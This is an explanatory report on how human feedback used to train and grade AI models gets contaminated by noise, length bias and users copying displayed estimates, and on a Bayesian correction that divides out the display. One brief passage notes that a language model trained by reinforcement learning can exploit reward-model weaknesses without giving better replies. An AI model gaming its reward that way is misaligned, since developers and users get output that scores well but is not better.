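# Correcting contaminated human feedback with models of noisy but rational users

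## Human feedback as evidence, and the ways it is contaminated

Learning from human feedback trains a machine on people's judgments of its output instead of on a goal written as a formula. Developers use it when people can recognise good work more easily than they can define it, as with a clear summary or a tactful reply. Each judgment is evidence of what the person wants or knows, which nobody can observe directly. This evidence is often poor because the feedback is contaminated, meaning that it partly reflects random error, a systematic bias, or data the system already has.

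One remedy starts with a user model, which assigns a probability to each answer a person might give, based on what they know or want and what they have just seen. A statistician can then use the model to infer the person's knowledge or preferences from their answers. The user models in this report assume that people make mistakes but are in some sense rational, and the quality of the correction is limited by how well that assumption holds.

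### From answers to a reward model

The best-known version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward, and in RLHF the reward comes from a model of human judgment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and marked the better clip in each pair. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that its scores predicted the contractors' choices. A second network learned to behave in ways that earned high scores, and the contractors then judged clips of the new behaviour. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, although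 the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for that movement by hand.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers apply the same idea to chatbots. A language model learns first from a large body of text and then from examples of good replies. Annotators compare pairs of replies to the same question, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the earlier version. One example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments on chatbot replies. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who had already left office. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred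 the second, longer reply.

Human feedback usually takes the form of comparisons between replies, but Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also covers scores from 1 to 5 for a single reply and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in public chatbots. Lambert points out that a preferred reply need not be correct, only judged better than the alternative. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, and outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than other AI systems.

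The final step of the pipeline, reinforcement learning, makes contamination harmful because it trains the language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn to exploit a weakness in the reward model without giving better replies. Errors in the annotators' answers can therefore cause faults in the chatbot's behaviour.

### What one answer is worth

Probability theory gives the word "evidence" an exact meaning. Take the hypothesis that reply A is better than reply B. Its prior is its probability before the annotator answers, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the annotator's answer on the supposition that the hypothesis is true. (The name confuses many people, since it refers to the probability of the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls it "unfortunate, but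 now unavoidable".) Bayes' theorem connects the three, and its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the answer if A is better, divided by the probability of the same answer if B is better.

Suppose that, based on earlier data, A has a 25% chance of being the better reply, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. An annotator who identifies the better reply 80% of the time picks A. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 3, and the probability that A is better rises from 25% to 57%. If a second annotator of the same quality also picks A, the odds become 16 to 3, or 84%. The calculation is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because we can add the pieces of evidence together. The prior is −1.10, and each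 vote for A adds 1.39.

The second step is valid only if the second annotator worked independently. If that annotator copied the first, the extra vote adds no information and the probability should stay at 57%.

The example assumed the figure of 80%. A user model has to supply it, and the standard one for comparisons is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the values of the two replies to the annotator and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. At β = 0 the annotator tosses a coin. At a very large β the annotator almost never errs. With β = 1, a difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of picking A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The 80% of the example corresponds to a difference of 1.39, because in this model the log-odds of a choice are simply β times the difference in value.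 Choice of this kind, in which people pick better options more often but not always, is noisily rational choice.

The formula is much older than machine learning. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now usually named after them. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Another derivation, from 1955, assumes only that odds multiply along a chain. For example, if people prefer A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. A similar model, from Louis Thurstone's work of 1927, uses the normal curve instead, and the two usually fit data about equally well.

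Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the formula beyond explicit comparisons. For example, when a person switches off a robot instead of letting it carry on, the robot can treat that choice as evidence about the value of what it was about to do. They also argued for the formula on the grounds that it is the maximum-entropy (least committal) distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average.

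Fitting a reward model usually means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under this formula. Adding the same amount to every reply's value leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues note, only differences in value are identifiable (recoverable in principle from unlimited data of this kind). Deciding how large β should be is a separate and harder problem.

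### Noise, bias and dependence

The annotator with the two replies about South Africa can go wrong in different ways. The simplest error is a misclick, where the annotator means to choose the Ramaphosa reply but hits the other button. Misclicks are noise, and so are errors caused by fatigue and choices between replies so close that the same person might choose differently tomorrow.

Human feedback contains a fair amount of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbot replies, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. People who pick the reply they really prefer 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their choices at that rate, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The match is rough, because participants could also answer "about the same",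 and a few may have changed their minds for good reasons. Agreement was 74% where the first answer had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better". The choice formula predicts a gap in that direction, but with so few participants this one could be chance.

Some errors do not become rarer as the difference in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that raters make mistakes at a constant rate even on easy pairs, so they assumed a 10% chance that each answer was random. Without this adjustment, the formula with β = 1 and a difference of 5 gives an error rate below 1%. The adjustment raises it to nearly 6%, which keeps a single misclick on a lopsided pair from distorting the scores.

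More data corrects for noise, provided the errors are independent and the annotators do better than chance. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Noise of this kind increases the amount of feedback needed, but does not lead to the wrong answer in the long run.

A habit of favouring longer replies biases feedback, because it pushes annotators' choices in the same direction every time. Suppose reply B is better than reply A by 0.5, but A is longer, and its length affects annotators as much as an extra 1.0 of value would. With β = 1, 62% of them will pick A. Asking a thousand people instead of ten only gives a more precise estimate of that 62%, and a reward model that omits the habit will end up almost certain that the worse reply is better.

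Length is the standard example because it is easy to measure. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in one set of human preferences the chosen replies averaged about 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. The difference is under 2%, but training can enlarge it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data. Attempts to remove the skew can also overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related bias in every reward model it tested, but several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against long-windedness, penalised long replies instead. Lambert lists other biases that preference data can carry, including undue weight on a reply's opening words and a liking for replies that flatter the user or agree with the user's existing beliefs.

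A skew towards longer replies does not prove bias, since longer replies are sometimes better. In the PRISM example, the longer reply was also the correct one, so we cannot tell from the click whether the annotator chose it for its length or its correctness.

Now suppose the screen shows the machine's own score for the Ramaphosa reply, 8 out of 10, and the annotator also enters 8. The answer may be accurate and still give the machine no new information. If the machine records the 8 as an independent opinion, even though it depends on data the machine already has, its estimate will stay the same but its confidence will become too high. A hundred more annotators who do the same will raise that confidence further.

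Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, break the mechanism into three steps. The system shows the user its training data, or a statistic computed from them, asks for feedback, and then updates its model as if that feedback were independent of the training data. Together these steps lead to double use of data, because the same data count once directly and again through the feedback they influenced. Chance patterns in the training data then seem to be confirmed, and predictions on new cases get worse. Yet users often need to see what the model has learned before they can give useful feedback on it.

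People do follow such displays. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators assign themes to excerpts from recorded community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted so many of them that the overall distribution of labels changed. They were no faster than the unaided group, but in most comparisons they reported more confidence in their answers. Language models also scored significantly higher when graded against the assisted labels. Each excerpt had five annotators, and a label needed three votes. This routine safeguard against individual error is weak here because all five had seen the same suggestions.

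### Two meanings of "rational"

Researchers who build user models often call their users rational, but they mean two different things. For Jeon and colleagues, β measures "how rational the human is", and a rational person picks better options more often. Daee and colleagues call users rational if they combine their private knowledge with the machine's display according to Bayes' theorem and then report the result. This second kind of user is a Bayesian user.

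People can have either trait without the other. A user who weighs the display against private knowledge exactly as Bayes' theorem requires may still misclick one time in ten. Another may never misclick but consistently report judgments that give the display twice the weight it deserves.

Each meaning supports a different correction. If people choose noisily, the remedy is to limit how far any one answer can move the estimate. A vote from an annotator who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, while a vote from one who is right 55% of the time multiplies them by only 1.2. If people are Bayesian users, the machine can use its record of what it displayed to remove the display's contribution from the answer. What remains is the latent user knowledge, which is whatever the person knows beyond the training data and the display.

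Neither correction can replace the other. A method that measures reliability by how well people's answers fit the current scores will rate an annotator who always repeats the displayed score as extremely reliable, and will give those uninformative answers extra weight. When a user who saw a high score accidentally enters a very low one, subtraction treats the mistake as strong private knowledge.

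Neither method corrects for the habit of favouring longer replies. The standard formula, when fitted to biased choices, counts length as part of a reply's value, and subtracting the display leaves the habit in place as if it were something the user knew. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, observe that most methods for learning from feedback assume people are noisy but unbiased, which they reject as plainly wrong. To correct for bias, a user model needs a separate term for it, like the extra 1.0 for length in the example above. It also needs some evidence besides the choices themselves that the term measures a bias and not a real liking for fuller answers.

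## Counting the same data twice when users see the machine's estimates

The data are counted twice only when a system takes all three of the steps that Daee and colleagues identified: it shows users its estimates, asks them for feedback, and treats their answers as independent of the data. Designers usually want to keep the first two steps, so the assumption of independence is the one left to change. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how much damage this assumption does.

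### The arithmetic

Suppose a machine is estimating how much a certain word in a product review raises the star rating, on an arbitrary scale. Its training data give an estimate of 2 with a variance of 1. The user has read other reviews, which on their own suggest 0, also with a variance of 1. If both sources of evidence follow normal distributions, Bayes' theorem combines the two estimates in a weighted average. Each estimate's weight is its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, and the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the two.

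A Bayesian user who sees the machine's 2 averages it with the private 0 and reports 1. The precision is 1 + 1 = 2, so the variance is 1/2. This is already the right answer, since it uses each source once. But a machine that treats the report as fresh evidence will average it with its own estimate again:

mean = (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1 + 2) = 4/3, variance = 1/3

The result is the same as averaging 2, 2 and 0. The training data have gone in twice and the user's knowledge once.

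The estimate is now too close to the machine's original figure, and the stated uncertainty is too small. The second error is more serious here. If both sources are unbiased, the average squared error of the double-counted estimate is 5/9, only slightly worse than the 1/2 that correct weighting would give, but the machine calculates it as 1/3. Intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time would contain it about 87% of the time.

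Repetition makes the overconfidence worse. Suppose the machine displays its new estimate, and the user combines it with the same private knowledge, forgetting that the display already includes it. The machine's estimate is 8/7 with a variance of 1/7 after the second round, and 16/15 with a variance of 1/15 after the third. The mean moves back towards 1 because the user's knowledge is now counted repeatedly too. But the variance roughly halves each time, although nobody has learned anything since the first round.

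In a model with many parameters, counting the same data twice leads to overfitting, or fitting chance patterns that will not recur in new data. Daee and colleagues had 500 training reviews and 824 words and phrases that might predict the rating, so some were bound to appear in highly rated reviews by chance. The machine cannot distinguish these from the useful ones, and a user's answer that merely moves towards the machine's estimate does not help.

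### Why a reliability setting does not solve it

An obvious response is to trust users less. A year earlier, *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2016) had presented a model in which trust in users is adjustable. It assumes that a user who estimates a word's weight gives the true weight plus normal error with variance ω², and that a user who says only whether a word is relevant is right with probability π. The researchers set π at 0.7 for real users, so the answer "relevant" multiplies the odds that the word matters by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

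The model then combines everything as follows:

p(parameters | data, feedback) ∝ p(feedback | parameters) × p(data | parameters) × p(parameters)

In general, the probability of the feedback could depend on the training data as well as the parameters, but the first factor on the right leaves the data out. This assumes that, once we know how much a word really matters, knowing the particular reviews in the training set wouldn't further help us predict what the user will say.

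In the 2016 experiment, the training data affected the order of the questions but could not affect the answers, because people had given them before the algorithm drew the data. Ten students and researchers first marked all 824 words as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. The algorithm then drew 100 training reviews at random, used them to decide which words to ask about, and looked up the answers. It repeated this 40 times with different reviews.

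Once the user sees the machine's estimate, their report is no longer independent of the training data, even when the parameters are held constant. In the worked example, suppose a different batch of reviews had led the machine to estimate 3, while the true weight and the user's private knowledge stayed the same. The user would have reported 1.5 instead of 1.

No value of ω² gives both the correct mean and the correct variance. To get the correct variance of 1/2, the machine must assign the report a variance of 1, but then the mean is 1.5. To get the correct mean of 1, it must treat the report as free of error, but then the variance is zero. Users' errors are now correlated with the machine's, and ω² doesn't capture this because it describes only how far users stray from the truth. Lowering π has a similar drawback because it discounts all answers equally, including those that contradict the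 estimate on the screen, which are the most likely to contain something new.

### Evidence that people absorb what they see

This matters only if people's answers do shift towards the estimates they see. In their later study, Daee and colleagues asked participants to set a slider for each of 70 keywords to show how likely the word was to help predict a rating. The sliders started at 0 for 23 people and at the machine's estimated probability for another 22. The second group's answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the machine's estimates, against 0.33 for the first group, who had not seen them. For "heavy", the machine's estimate was 0.20, and the average answer was 0.52 in the first group and 0.36 in the second. The paper lists the ten keywords on which the groups differed most clearly, and on all ten the second group's answers had shifted in the direction of the machine's estimate. With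 so few participants, the differences for single words could easily be chance, but it is harder to dismiss a shift in that direction on all ten.

The annotation experiment by Schroeder and colleagues is much larger, with over 7,000 annotations. Annotators mainly labeled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and could attach any of 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal". Some annotators saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The researchers also repeated the plain-list condition with a second model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

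When annotators worked unaided, a majority of the five assigned to each excerpt chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. That rose to between 81% and 87% when annotators saw the proposals, depending on the format. The share of proposals that all five annotators accepted rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The number of excerpts labeled as describing people who based their vaccine decision on data rose from 4 to 19, so someone studying these conversations would have drawn a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

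The researchers used the F1 score to measure the resulting rise in the models' grades. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of all correct labels that the model finds.

| Labels used as the correct answers | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From unaided annotators | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From annotators who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

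This double counting happens in grading instead of training, because the model's output is the answer being graded and also influences the annotators who write the answer key.

The experiment cannot rule out that the annotators were right to accept the suggestions, because the task is subjective and has no independent answer key. Carelessness does not seem to explain the result, since aided annotators failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others. Even if the annotators were right, 0.79 is not a reliable score for GPT-4. The user in the worked example was also right to move from 0 to 1, but the machine still erred by treating the report as independent. If the suggestions did improve the labels, GPT-4's score should be higher than 0.47, but these data cannot show how much higher.

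Schroeder and colleagues chose a deliberately ambiguous task and hired crowdworkers, who may be easier to sway than specialists. Experts also take up suggestions. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), they adopted 60% of the items an AI system had extracted for them, though that figure does not show how many they would have picked unaided.

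The problem also arises when there are clear right answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with errors planted by the researchers. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Some of that gap reflects the difficulty of the rules rather than the influence of the AI's suggestions, and without an unaided group we can't tell how much. Still, participants missed errors most often where they had the least knowledge of their own to check the figures against.

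Recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on users' ratings, had the same problem long before language models. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) found that people shift their ratings towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it is accurate. Those ratings then go back into the system, and *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) describes this as contamination of the system's later inputs. None of these studies settles the stronger claim that people give the prediction the weight Bayes' theorem would.

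### Why a validation set does not help

Developers normally guard against overfitting by fitting the model to a training set and checking its predictions on a separate validation set. The check works because the validation set has its own chance patterns, which did not influence the model.

A validation set no longer provides an independent test of the model once users can see the results and respond to them. A user who changes an answer because the score went down is fitting the model to the validation set by hand. Daee and colleagues write that the validation set is then "effectively only another training dataset".

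*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large this effect can be even when the data contain nothing to learn. Its simulation used 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label assigned as if by coin toss, split into a training half and a validation half. A simulated analyst kept an attribute only if it was correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and by at least one standard deviation of what chance would produce. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass this test by luck, each with a correlation of only about 0.015 with the label. A classifier that took a majority vote of 500 such attributes scored over 63% on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50%.

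People can run into similar trouble, even though they search less systematically. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 machine-learning practitioners to improve a program that classified reviews as positive or negative by adding and removing words while watching its score on a validation set. On average, their changes did not improve its performance on a third set that they never saw. By contrast, participants in Daee and colleagues' slider study gave one round of answers and saw no running score, and their feedback improved predictions on unseen reviews even without any correction. Feedback can therefore still help when data are counted twice, though it helps less.

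Testing on a third data set that stays hidden gives a fair measure of final performance. The test can reveal the damage but not repair it, because it can't identify which answers merely repeated the displayed estimates. Setting this data aside also leaves less for other uses, and developers mostly ask users for help when data are scarce.

Dwork and colleagues describe a way to reuse a validation set safely by limiting what it reveals. If the training and validation scores are close, their algorithm reports only that they are close. If they differ, it gives a figure with random noise added. This prevented the false 63% in the coin-toss experiment. But the method protects only the validation set. A user who sees the machine's training-set estimate of 2 will still report 1, and the machine will arrive at 4/3.

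The source of the correct answers matters too. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 school students look for arthritis in knee X-rays, with and without help from a classifier. Help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when they were graded against labels from the public collection that had also supplied the classifier's training labels. Graded against a separate panel of radiologists, they improved from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The comparison is weak because the panel considered only 27 of the 50 images clear enough to grade. Still, if the collection contains a systematic error, the classifier learns it, and a student who accepts the classifier's mistake is marked correct.

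The surest way to avoid double counting is to collect users' judgments before showing them the machine's estimates. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reveals a language model's labels only after annotators have recorded their own, which keeps their first judgments independent. This suits tasks that people can do unaided. When users need to see the estimate to give useful feedback on it, the machine has to infer what they knew beforehand from their answer and what it showed them.

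## Recovering what the user knows by inverting Bayes' theorem

In their slider study, Daee and colleagues knew which estimates they had shown, so they could treat the displayed estimate as the prior and the user's answer as the posterior. From these they could work backwards to the latent user knowledge, which is the evidence that would take a Bayesian user from one to the other. The doctoral thesis *Probabilistic user modelling methods for improving human-in-the-loop machine learning for prediction* (2021), which includes this work, presents it as part of a general approach of building one probabilistic model of both the data and the user, then inferring its unknowns together.

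### The inversion step by step

Let θ be an unknown quantity, such as the weight of a word in a model that predicts star ratings, and let D be the training data. The method has four steps.

1. The machine computes its posterior, p(θ | D), and displays it.

2. The user has some latent knowledge K. The user model assumes that the user takes the display as a prior, updates it on K by Bayes' theorem and reports the result:

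   answer(θ) ∝ p(K | θ) × p(θ | D)

3. The machine has both the answer and the display, so it can divide one by the other:

   p(K | θ) ∝ answer(θ) / p(θ | D)

4. The machine updates its model with this recovered likelihood instead of the raw answer:

   p(θ | D, K) ∝ p(K | θ) × p(θ | D)

The symbol ∝ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. The division shows only how strongly K favours each value of θ, which is enough to apply Bayes' theorem. It doesn't reveal what K is, such as whether the user has read hundreds of other reviews or worked in a kitchen shop.

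In the earlier example with normal distributions, the machine displayed an estimate of 2 with a variance of 1, the user's private estimate was 0 with a variance of 1, and the user reported 1 with a variance of 1/2. To divide one normal distribution by another, we subtract their precisions, which leaves a precision of 2 − 1 = 1. We also subtract their precision-weighted means, which gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The machine therefore recovers an estimate of 0 with a variance of 1, which is what the user knew. Combining this with the training data gives 1 with a variance of 1/2, whereas double counting gave 4/3 with a variance of 1/3.

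The recovery worked because the user reported a variance as well as a mean. A reported mean of 1 alone would fit a private estimate of 0 with a variance of 1 and a private estimate of −1 with a variance of 2 equally well. Few people can state a variance for the weight of a word in a regression model, so it helps to ask them something simpler.

### From weights to relevance

Daee and colleagues asked people only whether a word was relevant to a review's rating. The model is a linear regression, which predicts the rating by multiplying each word's count by its weight and adding up the results. The regression is sparse, meaning it treats most words as having no effect.

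A spike-and-slab prior expresses this belief. Under this prior, each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − ρ (the spike) and otherwise comes from a normal distribution centred on zero (the slab). *Convergent Expectation Propagation in Linear Models with Spike-and-slab Priors* (Hernández-Lobato and Hernández-Lobato, 2011) explains that the prior is most useful when a model has more attributes than training cases, because limiting the number of influential attributes reduces overfitting.

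A word is relevant if its weight comes from the slab. In their 2016 study of the same kind of reviews, Daee and colleagues set ρ at 0.3, so the expected number of relevant words before seeing any data was about 247 out of 824. The slab had a standard deviation of 0.1, with ratings and word counts each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so even a relevant word would usually have a small effect. When the researchers fitted the model to all of their more than 5,000 reviews, only 39 words had a probability of relevance above 70%. With a few hundred reviews, it is much less certain which words are relevant, and a user's general knowledge of English can help.

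The machine shows the user its posterior probability that each word is relevant. It cannot compute this exactly, because each of the 824 words may be relevant or not, which makes 2 to the power of 824 combinations, or about 10 to the power of 248. The standard shortcut is expectation propagation, an algorithm that replaces each word's spike-and-slab prior with a normal curve, because normal curves are easy to multiply. To improve the curve for one word, the algorithm divides that curve out of the overall approximation and puts the exact prior in its place. It then computes the mean and variance of the result and chooses a new curve that gives the overall approximation the same mean and variance. It repeats this for all the words until the curves stop changing. Step 3 applies the same division to the user's answer.

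The displayed probability is therefore an approximation, and it can be a poor one. Hernández-Lobato and Hernández-Lobato warn that the usual form of the algorithm may not converge when there are very few training cases. An inaccurate display does no harm in step 3, because the user reacted to the displayed number, so that is the number to divide by. But the machine's own posterior remains inaccurate, and step 4 uses it again.

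### The user's odds divided by the machine's odds

For a yes-or-no question, a single probability is a complete distribution, so the user no longer has to report a variance. Let m be the machine's probability that a word is relevant and u the user's answer. Step 3 gives u/m for "relevant" and (1 − u)/(1 − m) for "not relevant". Only the ratio between these two numbers matters, and it is

likelihood ratio = [u/(1 − u)] / [m/(1 − m)]

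which is the user's odds divided by the machine's odds. In log-odds, the machine subtracts its own figure from the user's.

In the slider study, the machine gave "recommend" a 16% chance of being relevant, which is odds of 0.19. Users who saw that figure answered 0.74 on average, or odds of 2.85. The ratio is about 15, so a Bayesian user who gave this answer must have had evidence about 15 times more probable if the word is relevant than if it is not. That is slightly weaker than two independent votes for relevance from an annotator who is right 80% of the time, since each vote multiplies the odds by 4.

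For "best", the machine's probability was 0.89 and the users' average was 0.90, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.1. The users were confident that the word mattered, but the machine's probability was already high, so their answers added almost nothing.

The machine's probability that "disappointed" was relevant was 0.99, and the users' average was 0.96. The odds fall from 99 to 24, a ratio of about 0.24. Under the user model, this implies that people who are 96% sure the word is relevant have private evidence of about 4 to 1 that it is not. That would be true of a Bayesian user, who would have left the slider at 0.99 if they had nothing to add and raised it if they had any supporting knowledge. It is hard to believe of real people, because almost anyone would expect "disappointed" to go with a low rating. More likely, some users avoided the end of the scale or saw no real difference between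 96% and 99%.

These figures are averages, but the method divides each user's own answer by the display, so a ratio calculated from an average may not describe any individual user. If 21 of the 22 users had left "disappointed" at 0.99 and one had set it to 0.33, the average would also be 0.96. The method would then find no new information in 21 of the answers and evidence of about 200 to 1 against relevance in the last one.

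The next table compares the correction with multiplying the machine's odds by the user's odds, which treats the user as having started from even odds and never seen the display.

| Word | Machine | Users' average | Likelihood ratio | Result without correction | Result with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.74 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| best | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
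| disappointed | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

Without correction, the machine becomes overconfident about "best" and "disappointed", as we would expect when the same data is used twice. The effect on "recommend" is larger. The users had already taken the machine's low estimate into account when they settled on 0.74, so counting it again keeps the probability from rising above one half, despite their strong disagreement. The correction gives people more influence where they disagree with the machine and less where they agree with it.

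The last column repeats the users' answers, so for a single word the machine could copy the answer and skip the division. The division matters because the data link the relevance of different words. Suppose two words nearly always appear in the same reviews, and the data show that exactly one of them affects the rating but not which. The machine displays 0.5 for each. A user raises the first to 0.9 and leaves the second alone. If the machine copied these answers, it would end up with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which contradict the data because they should sum to 1. If it divides instead, it recovers a ratio of 9 for the first word and 1 for the second. Applying both ratios to its joint posterior gives 0.9 for the first word and 0.1 for the second.

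Dividing word by word would double-count what a more sophisticated user knows. Someone who knew that only one of the two words could matter would raise the first to 0.9 and also lower the second to 0.1. The machine would treat these changes as separate evidence, a ratio of 9 in favour of the first word and another of 9 against the second, and end up at 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The method suits a user who considers each word on its own and leaves the machine to work out the consequences for other words.

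In the 2016 model of Daee and colleagues, a word's log-odds of relevance are the sum of three terms, for the prior, the training data and the feedback. If the reliability setting assumes that users are right 70% of the time, "relevant" always adds 0.85, whatever the machine had estimated. The correction makes the feedback term depend on the estimate displayed, so it adds 2.70 for "recommend" and 0.11 for "best", and subtracts 1.42 for "disappointed".

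The same correction appears in a more general rule for combining opinions. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider two sources that each report a probability for the same claim after starting from the same prior. Multiplying their odds counts the prior twice, so the right formula divides the product by the prior odds once. This formula requires that both reports be calibrated (claims given a probability of 80% must turn out true 80% of the time) and that the evidence behind them be independent once we know whether the claim is true. In the slider study, a user's answer contains the machine's whole posterior, not only its prior, so the machine has to divide by the whole posterior.

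The rule also applies to people who see no display. If a person and the machine both start from a prior of 0.3, a person with no opinion about a word should answer 0.3. If the machine multiplied its odds by the odds of that answer, 3/7, it would lower its estimate for no reason. It should first divide the answer's odds by the prior odds, which gives a ratio of 1 and leaves its estimate unchanged.

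### Displays near 0 or 1

The paper gives the machine's probability for "great" as 1.00. If it were exactly 1, the method would fail, because no evidence can move a Bayesian user away from certainty. An answer of 1 would fit any latent knowledge, and an answer below 1 would be impossible. The formula would then produce expressions such as 0/0. Tammet and colleagues meet the same problem when one source reports 0 and the other reports 1. They point out that if a program returns 1/2 in that case, the value comes from a convention rather than from the rule.

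A regression with limited data should not reach complete certainty, so the 1.00 is presumably rounded, and rounding hides large differences at this end of the scale. Suppose a user sets the slider for "great" to 0.98. If the machine's unrounded probability was 0.996, the likelihood ratio is 0.20, but if it was 0.9999, the ratio is 0.005. The two probabilities look alike on a slider, and the user would have had the same reasons for the answer in either case, but the recovered evidence differs by a factor of 40.

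Small mistakes in setting a slider can also cause large errors in the odds. On a slider with steps of 0.01, moving down one step from 0.50 multiplies the odds by 0.96. Moving down one step from 0.99 halves them, and moving up one step makes them infinite. The largest errors therefore occur on the words about which the machine is most certain, where feedback is least needed.

Designers can avoid the worst cases by keeping both displays and answers between, say, 0.05 and 0.95. The likelihood ratio from one answer then cannot exceed 19 × 19 = 361. If the machine shows 0.95 when its real estimate is 0.99, it must divide by the odds for 0.95, because the user started from that figure, but it can still apply the resulting ratio to its own 0.99. A cap limits the errors without removing them, because a user who dislikes extreme answers will still seem to have evidence against every word that the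 machine rates highly.

### The user study

Daee and colleagues recruited 48 participants for the slider study and analysed the answers of 45, of whom 22 saw estimates and 23 did not. They then used the answers to update the model and measured its average squared error on reviews outside the training set.

| Feedback used | Test error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.835 | |
| Users who saw no estimates | 1.749 | 4.7% |
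| Users who saw estimates, uncorrected | 1.744 | 5.0% |
| Users who saw estimates, corrected | 1.705 | 7.1% |

Showing people the estimates made almost no difference until the researchers corrected for it. The correction increased the error reduction from the same answers by about 43%, from 0.091 to 0.130. In 2016, Daee and colleagues found that a model starting with 100 reviews needed about 90 more, chosen at random, to lower its error from 2.025 to 1.900. After the correction, one person's judgments of 70 words produced a similar reduction in a model that already had 500 reviews and so had less to gain from each new one.

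The comparison between 1.744 and 1.705 is the most convincing part of the study. Both figures come from the same answers by the same people, so a difference between the two groups of participants cannot explain the gap. The error fell for all 22 users, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent successes because they all responded to the same estimates. If dividing by those estimates improves one person's feedback, it will probably improve the next person's too. Repeating the study with new training reviews, new displays and new users would show how much the result depends on those particular estimates.

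The correction also helped the 10 users who said they had mostly ignored the estimates, which is harder to explain. If they had ignored the estimates, their answers contained nothing to remove, and the division should have introduced an error. The estimates may have influenced them more than they realised. Their sliders started at the machine's figure, and people often adjust too little from a starting point.

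The corrected system might also predict better for a reason unrelated to the display. For each word on its own, it replaces the machine's probability of relevance with the user's answer, while the uncorrected system combines the two. If people can judge which words matter better than the machine can from 500 reviews, that replacement will improve predictions whether or not anyone looked at the estimates.

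Daee and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by also applying the correction to the group that saw no estimates. The machine's estimates couldn't have influenced that group's answers, so if dividing them by the machine's odds had still reduced error, at least some of the benefit would have come from trusting people over the machine rather than from undoing double use of data. But they marked the correction as not applicable to this group and gave no figure for it. Their result shows that the correction improved predictions in this task, but not how much of the improvement came from undoing double use of data.

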